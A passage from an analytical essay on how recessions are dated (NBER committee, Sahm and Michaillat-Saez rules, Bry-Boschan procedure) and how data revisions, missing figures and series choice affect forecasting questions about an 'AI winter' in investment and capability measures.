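Statistical work suggests that the committee's dates are less arbitrary than its method. In 1989 the economist James Hamilton published a regime-switching model, in which the economy is always in one of two states, each with its own average growth rate, and moves between them with fixed probabilities. Nothing in the model requires either state to be a recession. When Romer and Romer fitted it to quarterly output from 1947 to 2019, growth averaged 3.9% a year in one state and −1.6% in the other. The economy was in the low-growth state 14% of the time, for about 3.3 quarters at a stretch, and these periods closely matched the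 NBER's recessions. But the model classified each quarter using data from the whole period, including later quarters, and such models do worse in real time. Michaillat reports that two of them signalled the 2008 recession only in January 2009, a month after the committee announced it.

Romer and Romer also defend having a single arbiter, because it prevents confusion and stops people from choosing the dates that suit their politics. Bettors benefit in much the same way, since settling a bet depends more on everyone accepting the date than on its being exactly right.

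### Two quarters of falling output

The best-known rule uses a single data series and requires no judgment. It defines a recession as at least two consecutive quarters of falling real gross domestic product (GDP), the economy's total output adjusted for inflation.

The NBER rejects the rule that two consecutive quarters of falling GDP make a recession. The rule ignores depth, so two tiny falls count as much as two large ones. It also relies on a single measure and cannot identify the month in which a recession began. It misses the recession of 2001, in which output never fell for two quarters running. In 2022 it gave a false signal, because GDP fell in the first two quarters, by figures that statisticians later revised, but no recession followed. The Congressional Research Service's *Defining Recession* (2024) adds that the rule is slow, since it could not identify a recession that began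 in January until the second-quarter figures arrived in July.

### The Bry-Boschan procedure

In 1971 Gerhard Bry and Charlotte Boschan published a procedure that imitates the NBER's method for finding peaks and troughs in a monthly series. According to Estima's *BRYBOSCHAN Procedure*, the program replaces extreme values, looks for turning points in a smoothed version of the series, and then discards those that break its rules on order and length.

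Don Harding and Adrian Pagan published a simpler quarterly version in 2002. They define the cycle by the level of activity, according to the abstract of *Dissecting the cycle*, so slower growth alone does not produce a peak. The procedure has three main steps.

1. Find the local peaks and troughs. A quarter is a candidate peak if its value is higher than in each of the two quarters before it and the two after it. A candidate trough is lower than all four.
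2. Make peaks and troughs alternate. Where two peaks come in a row, drop the lower one. Where two troughs do, drop the shallower one.
3. Enforce minimum lengths. The usual settings, which Einian and Arnaud, in *Harding-Pagan (Quarterly Bry-Boschan) Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, use as defaults, are two quarters for a phase (peak to trough, or trough to peak) and five for a full cycle (peak to peak, or trough to trough).

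The five quarters match the 15 months that Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell, who developed the NBER's approach, required in 1946. The version in *The Australian Business Cycle* (2005), a paper from Australia's central bank, adds two checks. The first removes any peak lower than the trough before it and any trough higher than the peak before it. The second removes the first and last turning points if they do not stand out from the values at the ends of the series.

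Everyone who runs the procedure on the same data with the same settings will get the same dates. But it has no minimum depth, and its length conditions allow no exceptions. It therefore excludes a crash that ends within one quarter, however deep, whereas the committee could count it.

### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm designed her rule in 2019 to trigger government payments to households early in a recession, so it had to be simple and fast. It uses only the unemployment rate, u, which comes out in the first week of the following month. The first step is a three-month average:

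ū(t) = [u(t) + u(t − 1) + u(t − 2)] / 3

The rule signals a recession when

ū(t) − (lowest ū in the previous 12 months) ≥ 0.50 percentage points.

The Sahm rule is based on the observation that once unemployment has risen by half a percentage point, it has usually kept rising. In all nine recessions since 1960, the rule had signalled by the fourth month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024).

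Sources disagree about how many false alarms the rule has raised. J.P. Morgan called it "100% accurate" from 1959 until the pandemic (quoted in Fortune, 2026), but the Congressional Research Service lists a false alarm in November 1976. Tyler Atkinson of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, who used the unemployment figures as first published, adds another in November 1959 and near misses in 1967 and 2003 (*Rising unemployment does not mean recession is inevitable*). *Has the Recession Started?* (Michaillat and Saez, 2024) uses unrounded figures and finds no false alarm between 1960 and 2022. Even a simple rule can therefore have a disputed record if it does not specify which version of the data to use.

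The rule fails before 1960. In 1934, average unemployment was 4 percentage points above its recent low, but there was no recession. A threshold high enough to exclude that case would miss the 1990 recession, when average unemployment never rose more than 1.5 points above its low.

The half-point threshold does not suit every country either. The OECD's *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026) fitted a separate threshold to each of 32 countries, and Japan's was 0.1. Even with these fitted thresholds, 37% of the 154 alerts had no recession within a year before or after.

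### One series, two sets of dates

The table below shows invented figures for a company's quarterly spending on AI. Adapted to this spending, the Sahm rule would signal a downturn when the two-quarter average is at least 10% below its highest value in the previous four quarters.

| Quarter | Spending | Two-quarter average | Gap below recent high | Quarterly procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | – | – | |
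| 2 | 107 | 105.5 | – | |
| 3 | 112 | 109.5 | – | Candidate peak, dropped |
| 4 | 110 | 111 | – | |
| 5 | 111 | 110.5 | – | |
| 6 | 118 | 114.5 | none | |
| 7 | 126 | 122 | none | |
| 8 | 130 | 128 | none | Peak |
| 9 | 127 | 128.5 | none | |
| 10 | 120 | 123.5 | 3.9% | |
| 11 | 108 | 114 | 11.3% | |
| 12 | 100 | 104 | 19.1% | Trough |
| 13 | 106 | 103 | 19.8% | |
| 14 | 115 | 110.5 | 10.5% | |

Quarter 3 is a candidate peak because 112 is higher than 104, 107, 110 and 111. Quarter 8 is another. Spending dipped in quarter 4, but that quarter is not a trough because spending was lower two quarters earlier. With no trough between the two peaks, the procedure drops the lower one, in quarter 3. The only trough, in quarter 12, comes four quarters after the remaining peak, which satisfies the two-quarter minimum. The five-quarter minimum does not apply because only one peak and one trough remain.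 The Australian checks change nothing, since the peak of 130 is above both end values and the trough of 100 is below both.

The NBER counts a contraction from the quarter after the peak, so this one runs from quarter 9 to quarter 12. The Sahm-type trigger switches on in quarter 11 and is still on in quarter 14, after spending has risen for two quarters. Only quarters 11 and 12 count as a downturn under both methods.

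A question about whether a downturn would begin by the end of quarter 10 would resolve "yes" under the procedure and "no" under the trigger. The answers differ because the procedure dates the point when spending turned, while the trigger dates the point when the loss became large. If spending had slipped only to 129 and then 128, the procedure would still have marked a peak in quarter 8, at least until later figures overturned it, but the trigger would have stayed off.

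Both methods also identify turning points late. The peak in quarter 8 can be seen only once the figures for quarter 10 are available, and the trough only once those for quarter 14 are.

### Adding job vacancies

Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez tried to make the Sahm rule faster by adding a second series, the vacancy rate, which is the number of job openings as a share of the labour force. They calculate how far average unemployment has risen from its twelve-month low and how far average vacancies have fallen from their twelve-month high. Their indicator is the smaller of the two numbers:

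x = min(rise in unemployment, fall in vacancies)

Michaillat and Saez's indicator is the smaller of the rise in unemployment and the fall in vacancies, so it is high only if both have moved. Each series alone produces false alarms, but at different times. By their figures, unemployment had risen enough to reach Sahm's threshold in June 2003, when there was no recession, while vacancies had fallen much less. Vacancies had dropped in July 1967, also without a recession. Using the smaller number removes most of this noise, which allowed Michaillat and Saez to lower the threshold to 0.3 points. Their rule detected recessions an average of 0.8 months after they began, against 2.1 months for the Sahm rule, and identified all 15 recessions from 1929 to 2022 with no false alarm. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) applied the rule there and also found fewer false alarms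 than with unemployment alone.

They added a second threshold to express doubt. The lower one, 0.3, is the lowest that gives no false alarms between 1960 and 2022. The upper one, 0.8, is the highest that misses no recession in those years. The true boundary could be anywhere between them, so they treat every position as equally likely and calculate

probability of recession = (x − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3).

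In August 2024 the indicator stood at 0.54, which gives a 48% probability of recession. Extending the history back to 1929 brought in the recession of 1937, which required lowering the upper threshold to 0.6. With that threshold, the same August 2024 reading gave 80%.

### The false alarm of 2024

On 2 August 2024 the US government reported that unemployment had reached 4.3% in July. That raised the three-month average to 0.53 points above its low of the previous year, enough for the Sahm rule to signal a recession, but none followed. The most recent business-cycle peak dated by the NBER's committee is still February 2020, and the committee has never taken more than twelve months to announce a peak.

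The signal depended on rounding, because the official unemployment rate is published to one decimal place. Michaillat and Saez calculated that the unrounded figures gave only 0.49 for July and did not trigger the rule until August, at 0.54. Two people who had bet on whether the rule would trigger in July could both have claimed to win. Atkinson remarks that a labour market in which unemployment has risen by 0.49 points hardly differs from one in which it has risen by 0.51, but a contract has to resolve differently in the two cases.

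Sahm had warned beforehand that the rule's signal was probably exaggerated. Fortune (2024) reported her view that immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic had brought unusual numbers of people into the labour force. New arrivals count as unemployed while they look for work, so unemployment can rise without anyone losing a job. But the Congressional Research Service found that people entering or re-entering the labour force made up only about a third of the past year's increase in unemployment. Almost two thirds came from people whose jobs had ended or who had been laid off, mostly temporarily.

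Atkinson emphasised slow hiring. Layoffs had stayed low, whereas claims for unemployment insurance had risen notably in every real recession he examined. Output was also growing, at annual rates of 1.4% and 2.8% in the first two quarters of 2024.

The vacancy rule failed too, which counts against any explanation based on labour supply. Michaillat and Saez had argued that such shifts would not trigger their rule, because they should not raise unemployment and cut vacancies at the same time. Yet their indicator crossed its lower threshold in the spring of 2024, months before Sahm's crossed its own. Michaillat has since offered a better explanation. In 2022 there were about two vacancies for every unemployed person, which is extraordinarily high, and by 2024 there was about one, which he regards as full employment. The labour market had cooled a great deal from a boom without becoming weak,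 and a rule that measures only the distance from a recent high cannot distinguish that from a slump.

Michaillat took some time to accept that this had been a false alarm. In a 2025 guest post titled *Recession Detection Along the Anticipation-Precision Frontier*, he still thought a recession might have begun in late 2023 or mid-2024. In the October 2026 version of his paper, he treats the episode as a slowdown and tries to learn from it.

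For that paper he combined unemployment and vacancies in 95,832 ways, varying how he smoothed the data and how far back he looked for the last high or low. Only 1,028 of these indicators, none based on unemployment alone, could be given thresholds that identified all 15 recessions since 1929 with no false alarm. A perfect fit to the past is weak evidence when so many candidates are tried, so he also simulated choosing indicators in 1978, 1985 and later years, using only the data up to then. The simulated method identified all six recessions, first signaling them an average of 5.2 months before the committee announced them. It also signaled a recession in July 2024, with 100% probability.

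A third of the rules that had been perfect until the end of 2021 failed in that one episode. The rule he now prefers narrowly passed. It gives no warning up to 0.47 points, the level it reached in the slowdown, and puts the probability of recession at 100% once it reaches 0.53. In August 2026 it put that probability at zero. Rules chosen because they had given the earliest warnings in the past performed worst on new episodes, mainly because of 2024.

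### What carries over to AI

The three criteria carry over best to AI winters. The 1986 cut to DARPA's computing budget was deep enough to look like a winter, but it did not meet the diffusion criterion because other federal spending on AI was rising. A forecast question that required several separate series to worsen together, as Michaillat and Saez require of unemployment and vacancies, would have avoided that false positive.

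The committee can decide case by case whether a fall's depth "partly offset" its short duration. The author of a forecasting question has to state in advance how large a fall makes up for how short a duration, for instance by accepting either a 30% fall that lasts two years or a 60% fall that lasts one.

The false alarm of 2024 also has a parallel in AI spending. If companies build data centres at a frantic pace for a few years and then return to a rate that would have seemed enormous before the boom, spending will be far below its recent high. Observers will disagree about whether that is a winter or the end of a building boom.

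Rules based on levels can also mislead when normal growth is very slow or very fast. Romer and Romer note that Japan's output grew so slowly after 2012 that ordinary fluctuations produced several apparent recessions, while unemployment steadily fell. They propose defining a recession by a rapid rise in economic slack, meaning the shortfall from normal activity. For AI, where growth is fast, a rule based on levels would instead miss some downturns. If spending had been growing by 40% a year and then stayed flat for a year, it would end up 29% below its trend without having fallen. Measuring the shortfall would catch this, but only if people agreed on what normal growth was. Economists can estimate normal growth for a mature economy, but nobody has a comparable estimate for AI.

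The thresholds used for recessions do not transfer to AI winters. Sahm's half-point threshold is based on nine American recessions, and the NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* goes back to 1854. AI has two or three candidate winters, and historians dispute at least one of them. It is easy to find a threshold that fits so few cases. For example, a threshold of 32% would separate the false alarm of 1986 (31%) from the later fall in DARPA's spending on AI and robotics (at least 34%), but there would be no reason to trust it. Michaillat's rules were based on 15 recessions, and a third of the rules still failed on the next hard case.

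Economists can count a rule's errors by checking it against the NBER's dates. Anyone who back-tests a definition of an AI winter has to decide first which past periods were winters. If the definition identifies a winter in the 1970s, Wikipedia's editors would count that as a success, but a historian who thinks there was no winter then would count it as a false positive. Economists also have monthly data from government agencies, and AI has no equivalent for its past winters.

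A committee could make up for some of this, and an AI dating panel is one of the candidate definitions tested later. But the NBER had been publishing dates for more than thirty years before the Department of Commerce began printing them in 1961, and even then the department did not endorse them. A new AI panel would have no such record, and many of the people best qualified to join it would have a financial or career stake in its decisions.

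## How revised and missing data can change the answer

Committees and fixed rules both depend on published figures, which agencies keep revising for years. Revisions to American output figures for 2022, for example, reversed the answer to a simple question.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), GDP by Industry, and Corporate Profits (Revised)* (2022) showed real GDP falling at an annual rate of 1.6% in the first quarter of 2022 and 0.6% in the second, which met the popular two-quarter definition of a recession. The Bureau's *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024) revised the second-quarter figure to growth of 0.3%. The first quarter stayed negative, but one quarter of decline does not meet the definition. Ro (2024), in *The already mislabeled 'recession' of 2022 didn't happen, new data shows*, cites the journalist Ben Casselman's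 remark that the "technical recession" of early 2022 never happened.

Suppose that two people had bet on whether real GDP would fall in both of the first two quarters of 2022.

| Vintage | First quarter | Second quarter | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | −1.6% | −0.6% | Yes |
| September 2024 | Still negative | +0.3% | No |

A vintage is the version of a data series as it stood on a given date. The wording of this bet did not specify which vintage to use, so it would not be a mistake to settle it in either 2022 or 2024.

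Reversals of this kind are rare. This was the only quarter of the 20 from 2019 to 2023 whose direction changed in the 2024 update, and the average revision was 0.3 percentage points. But a revision can reverse an answer only when the figure is already close to the threshold, and those are the cases people argue about.

### Why published figures change

The most common reason is that some reports arrive late. The 2024 update added the Census Bureau's full surveys of capital spending, retailing, wholesaling and services for 2022, along with tabulations of that year's tax returns, 21 months after the year ended. They helped raise growth for 2022 as a whole from 1.9% to 2.5%, mostly because consumers and businesses had spent more than the earlier figures indicated. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2024) explains that its September updates can now revise figures from up to five years back. After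 that, it generally doesn't change them until the next comprehensive update.

Statisticians also replace quick samples with fuller counts, known as benchmarks. The agency's 2024 sources included a revised quarterly census of employment and wages. This census covers nearly every American employer, so it provides a check on the smaller monthly surveys.

A changed definition can alter a series even if nobody learns anything new about the economy. In 2024 the agency reclassified federal aid to troubled pension plans from financial transactions to capital transfers. A bigger change came in October 1999, when the government began counting business software as investment. Croushore and Stark's *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* reports that the revised figures from that month showed somewhat faster economic growth over the previous decade than earlier figures had.

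The last reason applies to anything measured against a trend. Economists call the difference between actual output and its estimated trend the output gap. Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, compared estimates of the gap made at the time with later ones for the same dates. The revisions were about as large as the gap, and they persisted for a long time. They came mostly from the difficulty of estimating a trend at the end of a series, before later data are available, and only in small part from revisions to the output data.

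This is a problem for defining an AI winter as a shortfall from normal growth. The invented figures below continue the earlier example of AI spending that grows by 40% a year and then stalls.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 100 | 140 | 196 | 196 | 225 | 259 | 298 |

In year 4, an analyst who treats 40% growth as normal calculates a trend of 274, which puts spending 29% below trend. Spending then grows by 15% a year. In year 7, the analyst fits a single constant growth rate to all seven years, which lowers the trend for year 4 to 191. Spending in year 4 is now slightly above trend, so the year no longer counts as a winter, even though nobody has revised the spending figures.

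### Indicators that work only in hindsight

Revisions also make warning signs look more reliable than they were. The US index of leading economic indicators combines several series that tend to turn before the economy does into a single number. Its compilers have from time to time changed its components and recalculated its past values. They could drop an indicator that missed a recession, and the recalculated index would then appear to have predicted that recession.

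Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, tested the index using the figures forecasters had at the time. According to McGuckin and Ozyildirim's summary, the index failed to predict industrial production in real time but succeeded when the test used its revised history. But Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) found that the index could forecast growth in industrial production in real time, and that another statistical combination of its ten components did slightly better.

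Tests like these require old vintages of the data, which researchers once had to collect from printed publications. Croushore and Stark assembled quarterly snapshots of the main American series in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (2001), each containing the data available to forecasters at the time. Stark and Croushore used such snapshots in *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2002) to show that forecast errors can look deceptively small when researchers use the latest data instead. The Philadelphia Fed still updates the collection every month as its *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, and anyone can download the first, second and third releases of selected series.

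AI has no public archive on this scale. Someone who back-tests a definition of an AI winter on today's venture capital figures for 2022 uses data that nobody had in 2022, so they will probably overestimate how well the definition would have worked.

### Late deals in venture capital databases

Venture capital databases, which record investments in young companies, add many deals only months after the money has changed hands, so the newest quarter nearly always looks worse than it was. Suppose a database has recorded 75% of a quarter's funding when it first publishes a total, and 95% three months later. If true funding falls by 5% from one quarter to the next, from 100 to 95, the database will at first show a fall of 25%, from 95 to about 71.

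| | Earlier quarter | Newest quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True funding | 100 | 95 | −5% |
| Both quarters in the newest release | 95 | 71.25 | −25% |
| Each quarter as first published | 75 | 71.25 | −5% |

The calculation behind the middle row is

apparent ratio = true ratio × (share recorded for the newest quarter / share recorded for the earlier one) = 0.95 × (0.75 / 0.95) = 0.75.

A question that required a fall of 20% would wrongly resolve "yes". With these shares, funding would have to grow by about 27% in one quarter for the newest figure to match the previous one.

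The last row suggests comparing first prints with first prints. The bias cancels out as long as the database always catches the same share of deals by the first release. That share could easily drop in a slump, when companies that have raised money on poor terms would rather not announce it. If the first release caught only 65% of the newest quarter, the total would be 61.75, and even the comparison of first prints would show a fall of 18%.

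Dividing each first published figure by the share of the final total it usually captures has the same weakness. It also requires old releases to estimate that share.

### Restated AI series

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual compilation of statistics on the field, shows how large the effect can be. Its 2022 report gives private investment in AI during 2021 as $96.5 billion in one place and $93.5 billion in another. The 2023 report gives $91.9 billion for 2022 and describes this as a 26.7% fall from 2021. That implies a 2021 total of about $125 billion, roughly a third more than the 2022 report gave.

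| Figure for 2021 | Where it comes from | Change to $91.9 billion in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| $93.5 billion | 2022 report | −1.7% |
| $96.5 billion | 2022 report | −4.8% |
| About $125 billion | Implied by the 2023 report | −26.7% |

Figures from the same publisher therefore imply either that investment barely moved or that it fell by more than a quarter. Deals recorded late could explain part of the difference, because the 2021 total published in 2023 had an extra year to include them. A wider search for AI companies would have a similar effect, and the totals alone don't show how much each contributed. If late deals were the main cause, the 26.7% fall is probably too large, because the 2022 total was still incomplete. If the wider search was the main cause, comparing the first published totals is misleading, because the 2022 total covers a broader set of companies than the 2021 total.

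Measures of AI capability change for a different reason. Test results mostly stay the same, but researchers revise the scale on which they place them. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index and re-estimates the whole index as results come in. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose new results widen the underlying gap between those two models by 10%. Because the gap has to remain 20 points on the index, every other gap shrinks by about 9%, and a year's progress of 14 points becomes 12.7. If a forecaster had defined a slowdown as less than 13 points a year, that year would now count as one, even if the models compared over it performed exactly as before.

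The evaluation group METR estimates an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system can complete half the time. In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the horizons again. The horizon had doubled about every 165 days since 2023 on the old tasks, and about every 131 days on the new ones. If a question had defined a slowdown as a doubling time of more than 150 days, its answer would have changed from "yes" to "no". The new tasks help researchers, who want the best current estimate, but bettors need the estimate they agreed to use.

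### When a figure never appears

In autumn 2025, a 43-day shutdown closed much of the US government and halted the monthly household survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations* confirmed that the agency had not collected the October survey data and would not collect them later. October 2025 therefore has no official unemployment rate, the first gap since the Labor Department began publishing the rate, according to The Washington Times (2025). Employers could still supply October payroll numbers from their records, as Wiseman explains in *Labor Department won't release full October jobs report due to 43-day shutdown*. The agency also cancelled the October report on consumer prices.

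The shutdown also delayed September's unemployment rate, and the delay led to a mismatch between one market and the official figure. The agency published the rate on 20 November. It was 4.4%, or 4.44% before rounding, according to MNI's *Unemployment Rise Puts FOMC Median Q4 Forecast In Sight*. Yet Orrery's *Will the September 2025 unemployment rate be 4.3%?* shows the contract for exactly 4.3% on Polymarket, a large prediction market, at 100 cents on the dollar, the price of a certain "yes".

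The likely explanation is a fallback clause, which appears in the November version of the market. Under Accrue's *November Unemployment Rate*, if a month's figure has not been published by the date scheduled for the next month's release, the market resolves according to the last available month. October's report was due on 7 November, when the last available rate was August's 4.3%. The September figure was published 13 days later. The September rules in Struct's *Will the September 2025 unemployment rate be 4.4%?* also excluded revisions after the first release, but that rule could not apply until there was a first release.

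For October, the same clause would substitute September's 4.4%. Nobody can say how far that is from the actual October rate, though the rate had reached 4.6% by November, according to CME Group.

Some contracts had no such clause. The rules for Struct's *Will annual inflation increase by 3.0% in October?* relied on a report that the agency never issued and included no instruction for that case. In the last trades listed, "yes" still sold for 99.9 cents. Inflation in September had been 3.0%, so traders may have expected whoever settled the market to carry that figure forward.

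In 2023, Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on real events, added a clause to its contracts on government data to prepare for a shutdown. Previously, a contract would have settled as "no" if the figure had not appeared by the last possible expiry date. The new clause extended that date until the data came out or until six months after the shutdown ended, whichever was sooner. Under this clause, a September contract would have stayed open until the official 4.4% was published, while an October contract could have tied up traders' money until May 2026 for a figure that would never be published.

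If a contract remains undecidable, Kalshi's *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024) allows the exchange to pay out at the last traded price. If the last trade valued "yes" at 10 cents, holders of "yes" receive 10 cents and holders of "no" receive 90. When the exchange considers that price unfair, a committee decides, and nobody can appeal. The exchange may also name a new data source. Paying out at the last price avoids a dispute about the facts, but in a thinly traded market it gives traders a reason to manipulate the price just before trading ends.

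Substitute sources may also disagree with the official one. MNI's *Chicago Fed Indicators Show Tick-Up In Unemployment Rate In Sept* reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago estimated September's unemployment rate at 4.34%. The official rate was 4.44% before rounding. These round to 4.3% and 4.4%, so a contract that fell back on the Chicago estimate would have paid the wrong people. The October estimate was 4.35%, on the boundary between two contracts, with a typical error of about a tenth of a point, according to MNI's *Chicago Fed Suggests Small Unemployment Uptick In October*.

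Missing data are a worse problem for questions about AI winters than for questions about unemployment, because the sources depend on the field they measure. A US government shutdown can interrupt the unemployment figures, but it has little to do with the unemployment rate. An AI winter, however, would cut the budgets of the groups that run benchmarks, compile investment totals and publish annual reports on AI, so the data are most likely to disappear when the answer should be "yes". A rule that resolves the question "no" when data are missing would produce false negatives. The historical records already have one untimely gap, after the National Research Council's figures for federal AI spending stop in 1988.

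### Choosing a vintage in advance

Writers of forecasting questions have five main remedies, and each has a cost.

| Remedy | How it would have worked above | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use the first print and ignore revisions | The 2022 output bet resolves "yes" within months | The answer can be wrong by later standards, and the newest venture figures are too low |
| Use a later vintage fixed in advance | The output bet resolves "no", but only if it waits for the September 2024 update | Money stays tied up, and the source may close or change its method |
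| Save a dated copy of the source | Both sides can prove what the 2022 AI Index report contained | Someone has to save it, and a copy does not settle which of two figures counts |
| Leave a margin around the threshold | A 25% fall in venture funding does not settle a question with a threshold of 20% | Some questions resolve late or not at all |
| Name a fallback source or figure | September's unemployment market could pay out without waiting | The substitute can give a different answer |

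For most bets the first print is the best choice, because it is available quickly and everyone can see it. Kalshi settles unemployment contracts this way, ignoring any revision published after a contract expires. The first print suits series with small revisions, such as the capital expenditure that large companies state in their annual reports. The sample question proposed earlier already uses it, by asking about five companies' spending "as first stated". Questions about venture funding need more care, because "first print" doesn't specify whether the figure for the earlier year should also be a first print. In the AI Index example, that choice changes the fall from 26.7% to at most 4.8%.

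Waiting for a later vintage helps only if the wait is long enough. The estimated change in US output for the second quarter of 2022 was −0.6% in the September 2022 release and still −0.6% just before the September 2024 update. A forecast resolved after an 18-month wait would have had the same answer as one resolved immediately. A one-year wait probably helps more with venture data, because deals reported late are a known and steady source of error.

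The Bureau of Economic Analysis keeps its superseded estimates in a public archive, but a commercial database may overwrite its old totals. The writer of a question should therefore save the relevant page on the day it appears, which takes little effort. The question should also name the exact table, because a single edition of the AI Index contained two totals for the same year.

A margin needs a middle zone between two thresholds. If the criteria require a 30% fall and the writer adds five points for safety, the threshold moves to 35%, where a small revision can still flip the answer. Michaillat and Saez use two thresholds for recessions, with uncertainty between them, and a forecast question can do the same. The zone's width should be based on the size of past revisions, though a zone set this way will sometimes fail. For American output, a margin of half a point would have exceeded the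 average revision, yet the figure of −0.6% would have cleared it and was later revised to a positive one.

A clause for a question about AI investment could combine several of these remedies:

> This question is about the percentage change in total private AI investment from 2027 to 2028. Both figures come from the same named table in the report's 2030 edition, as saved on the day of publication. The question resolves "yes" if investment fell by 35% or more, and "no" if it fell by less than 25% or rose. If it fell by at least 25% but less than 35%, the question resolves using the 2031 edition, with "yes" for a fall of 30% or more and "no" otherwise. If a required edition has not appeared by the end of its year, the same 30% threshold is applied to figures from a named second database. If that database has no figures either, the question is void.

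Taking both years' figures from the same edition avoids mixing definitions, and using the 2030 edition leaves an extra year for late reports of 2028 deals. A bettor may have to wait until the end of 2031 for an answer about 2028. The question would also be void if both sources closed, which is unfair to anyone who predicted a winter, but less unfair than automatically resolving it "no".

The ten-point zone in that clause is a guess, because the AI Index has too short a history to reliably estimate how much its figures are normally revised. The zone is narrow compared with the restatement of 2021, which moved the apparent fall by at least 22 points.

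## Measuring a fall in AI investment

A question about AI investment has to specify a data series as well as a vintage. The sample clause above used private investment in AI companies. A forecaster could also use the capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies, Nvidia's sales to data centres, the revenue of AI developers, or government research budgets. The answer for a given year can depend on which series is used. Private investment fell two years in a row just as the current boom was starting.

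### Capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta publish their capital expenditure every quarter, about a month after the quarter ends. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That was also 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. Their combined guidance for 2026 is $720 billion to $740 billion.

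None of the other series covers as much money as quickly. But it leaves out Oracle, Chinese companies and specialists such as CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI, and it includes spending that has nothing to do with AI, such as Amazon's on warehouses. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion of spending in the third quarter, or 65%. (Fitzgerald's text puts the share above 73%, which doesn't match his own dollar figures, so a question should cite the companies' filings rather than summaries of them.) If Amazon halved its spending outside AWS, the four companies' total would drop by almost 7% even if AI spending stayed the same.

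Supply problems can also lower the figure. In October Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because other companies delivered capacity late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

Leasing causes a larger distortion, because a company that switches from building to renting can seem to cut its investment while the same data centres get built. Meta has agreed to pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent them from 2028 and 2029. Other investors will pay the remaining $33 billion or so, and Fitzgerald is unsure whether even Meta's own share will appear in its capital expenditure. Definitions of capital expenditure also differ. Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon includes finance leases, which work much like buying on credit,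 but the company's guidance of $220 billion covers only cash spending. A forecasting question should therefore name the exact line in the accounts, such as cash purchases of property and equipment.

### Private investment in AI companies

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes its yearly investment totals from deals collected by the data company Quid. In 2025, private investment, mostly venture capital and private equity, came to $344.7 billion, more than double the 2024 figure. Corporate investment, which also includes mergers, minority stakes and public offerings, came to $581.7 billion. Neither total counts what cloud companies spend on their own data centres.

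Private AI investment is easy to confuse with total corporate investment, which also includes mergers. IEEE Spectrum reported that private AI investment had fallen by about a third in 2022, to $189.6 billion, but that was the corporate total. A merger doesn't necessarily give an AI company any more to spend, because the buyer's money goes to the previous owners.

Quid also defines AI companies broadly. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) lists $2.5 billion for a Chinese maker of electric cars as the largest private AI investment of 2022. The second-largest merger is the $17.2 billion purchase of Citrix, a business software company, and one of the top five public offerings is that of a Saudi food delivery firm. The value of such deals can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with AI.

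A few giant funding rounds now dominate the total. Quid recorded 5,505 private deals in 2025, of which only 28 exceeded $1 billion. One of these, OpenAI's $40 billion round, made up almost 12% of the year's investment. If OpenAI had closed it a few months later, in January 2026, the 2025 total would have been $40 billion lower. American companies received 83% of the money, so a worldwide total mostly reflects investment in the United States.

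One way to keep a few large deals from distorting the total is to count no more than $1 billion from any single deal. Another is to also require a fall in the number of newly funded companies, which would test whether the decline is widespread as well as deep. That number rose by 71% in 2025, so the boom reached many companies even though funding was concentrated in a few large deals.

### Nvidia's data-centre revenue

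Nvidia, which makes most of the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems, publishes its sales every quarter. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Data-centre revenue follows AI investment more closely than cloud companies' capital expenditure does, because capital expenditure also includes warehouses. But it leaves out rival chips, including those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. If Google replaced Nvidia's chips with its own, Nvidia's revenue would fall even if Google's computing power did not.

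Differences in quarter length can also distort growth figures. Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion next quarter, 12% more than the latest $115.8 billion, but secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the quarter will contain an extra week. Revenue per week would rise by only about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. The following quarter will have 13 weeks again and look weak by comparison. Nvidia's forecast also assumes no revenue from selling data-centre computing products to China, so trade restrictions can move this series even when demand for AI does not change.

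Companies that run the largest data centres bought $60.1 billion, or 56%, of the quarter's data-centre products. Sales to everyone else nearly tripled over the year, to $47.5 billion. A question about four cloud companies would miss much of this second group's spending, which is growing faster.

But much of the first group's spending appears twice, as Nvidia's revenue and as a cloud company's capital expenditure. A definition that required both series to fall would partly count the same dollars twice, so it would be a weaker test of diffusion than it appears.

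### What AI developers earn

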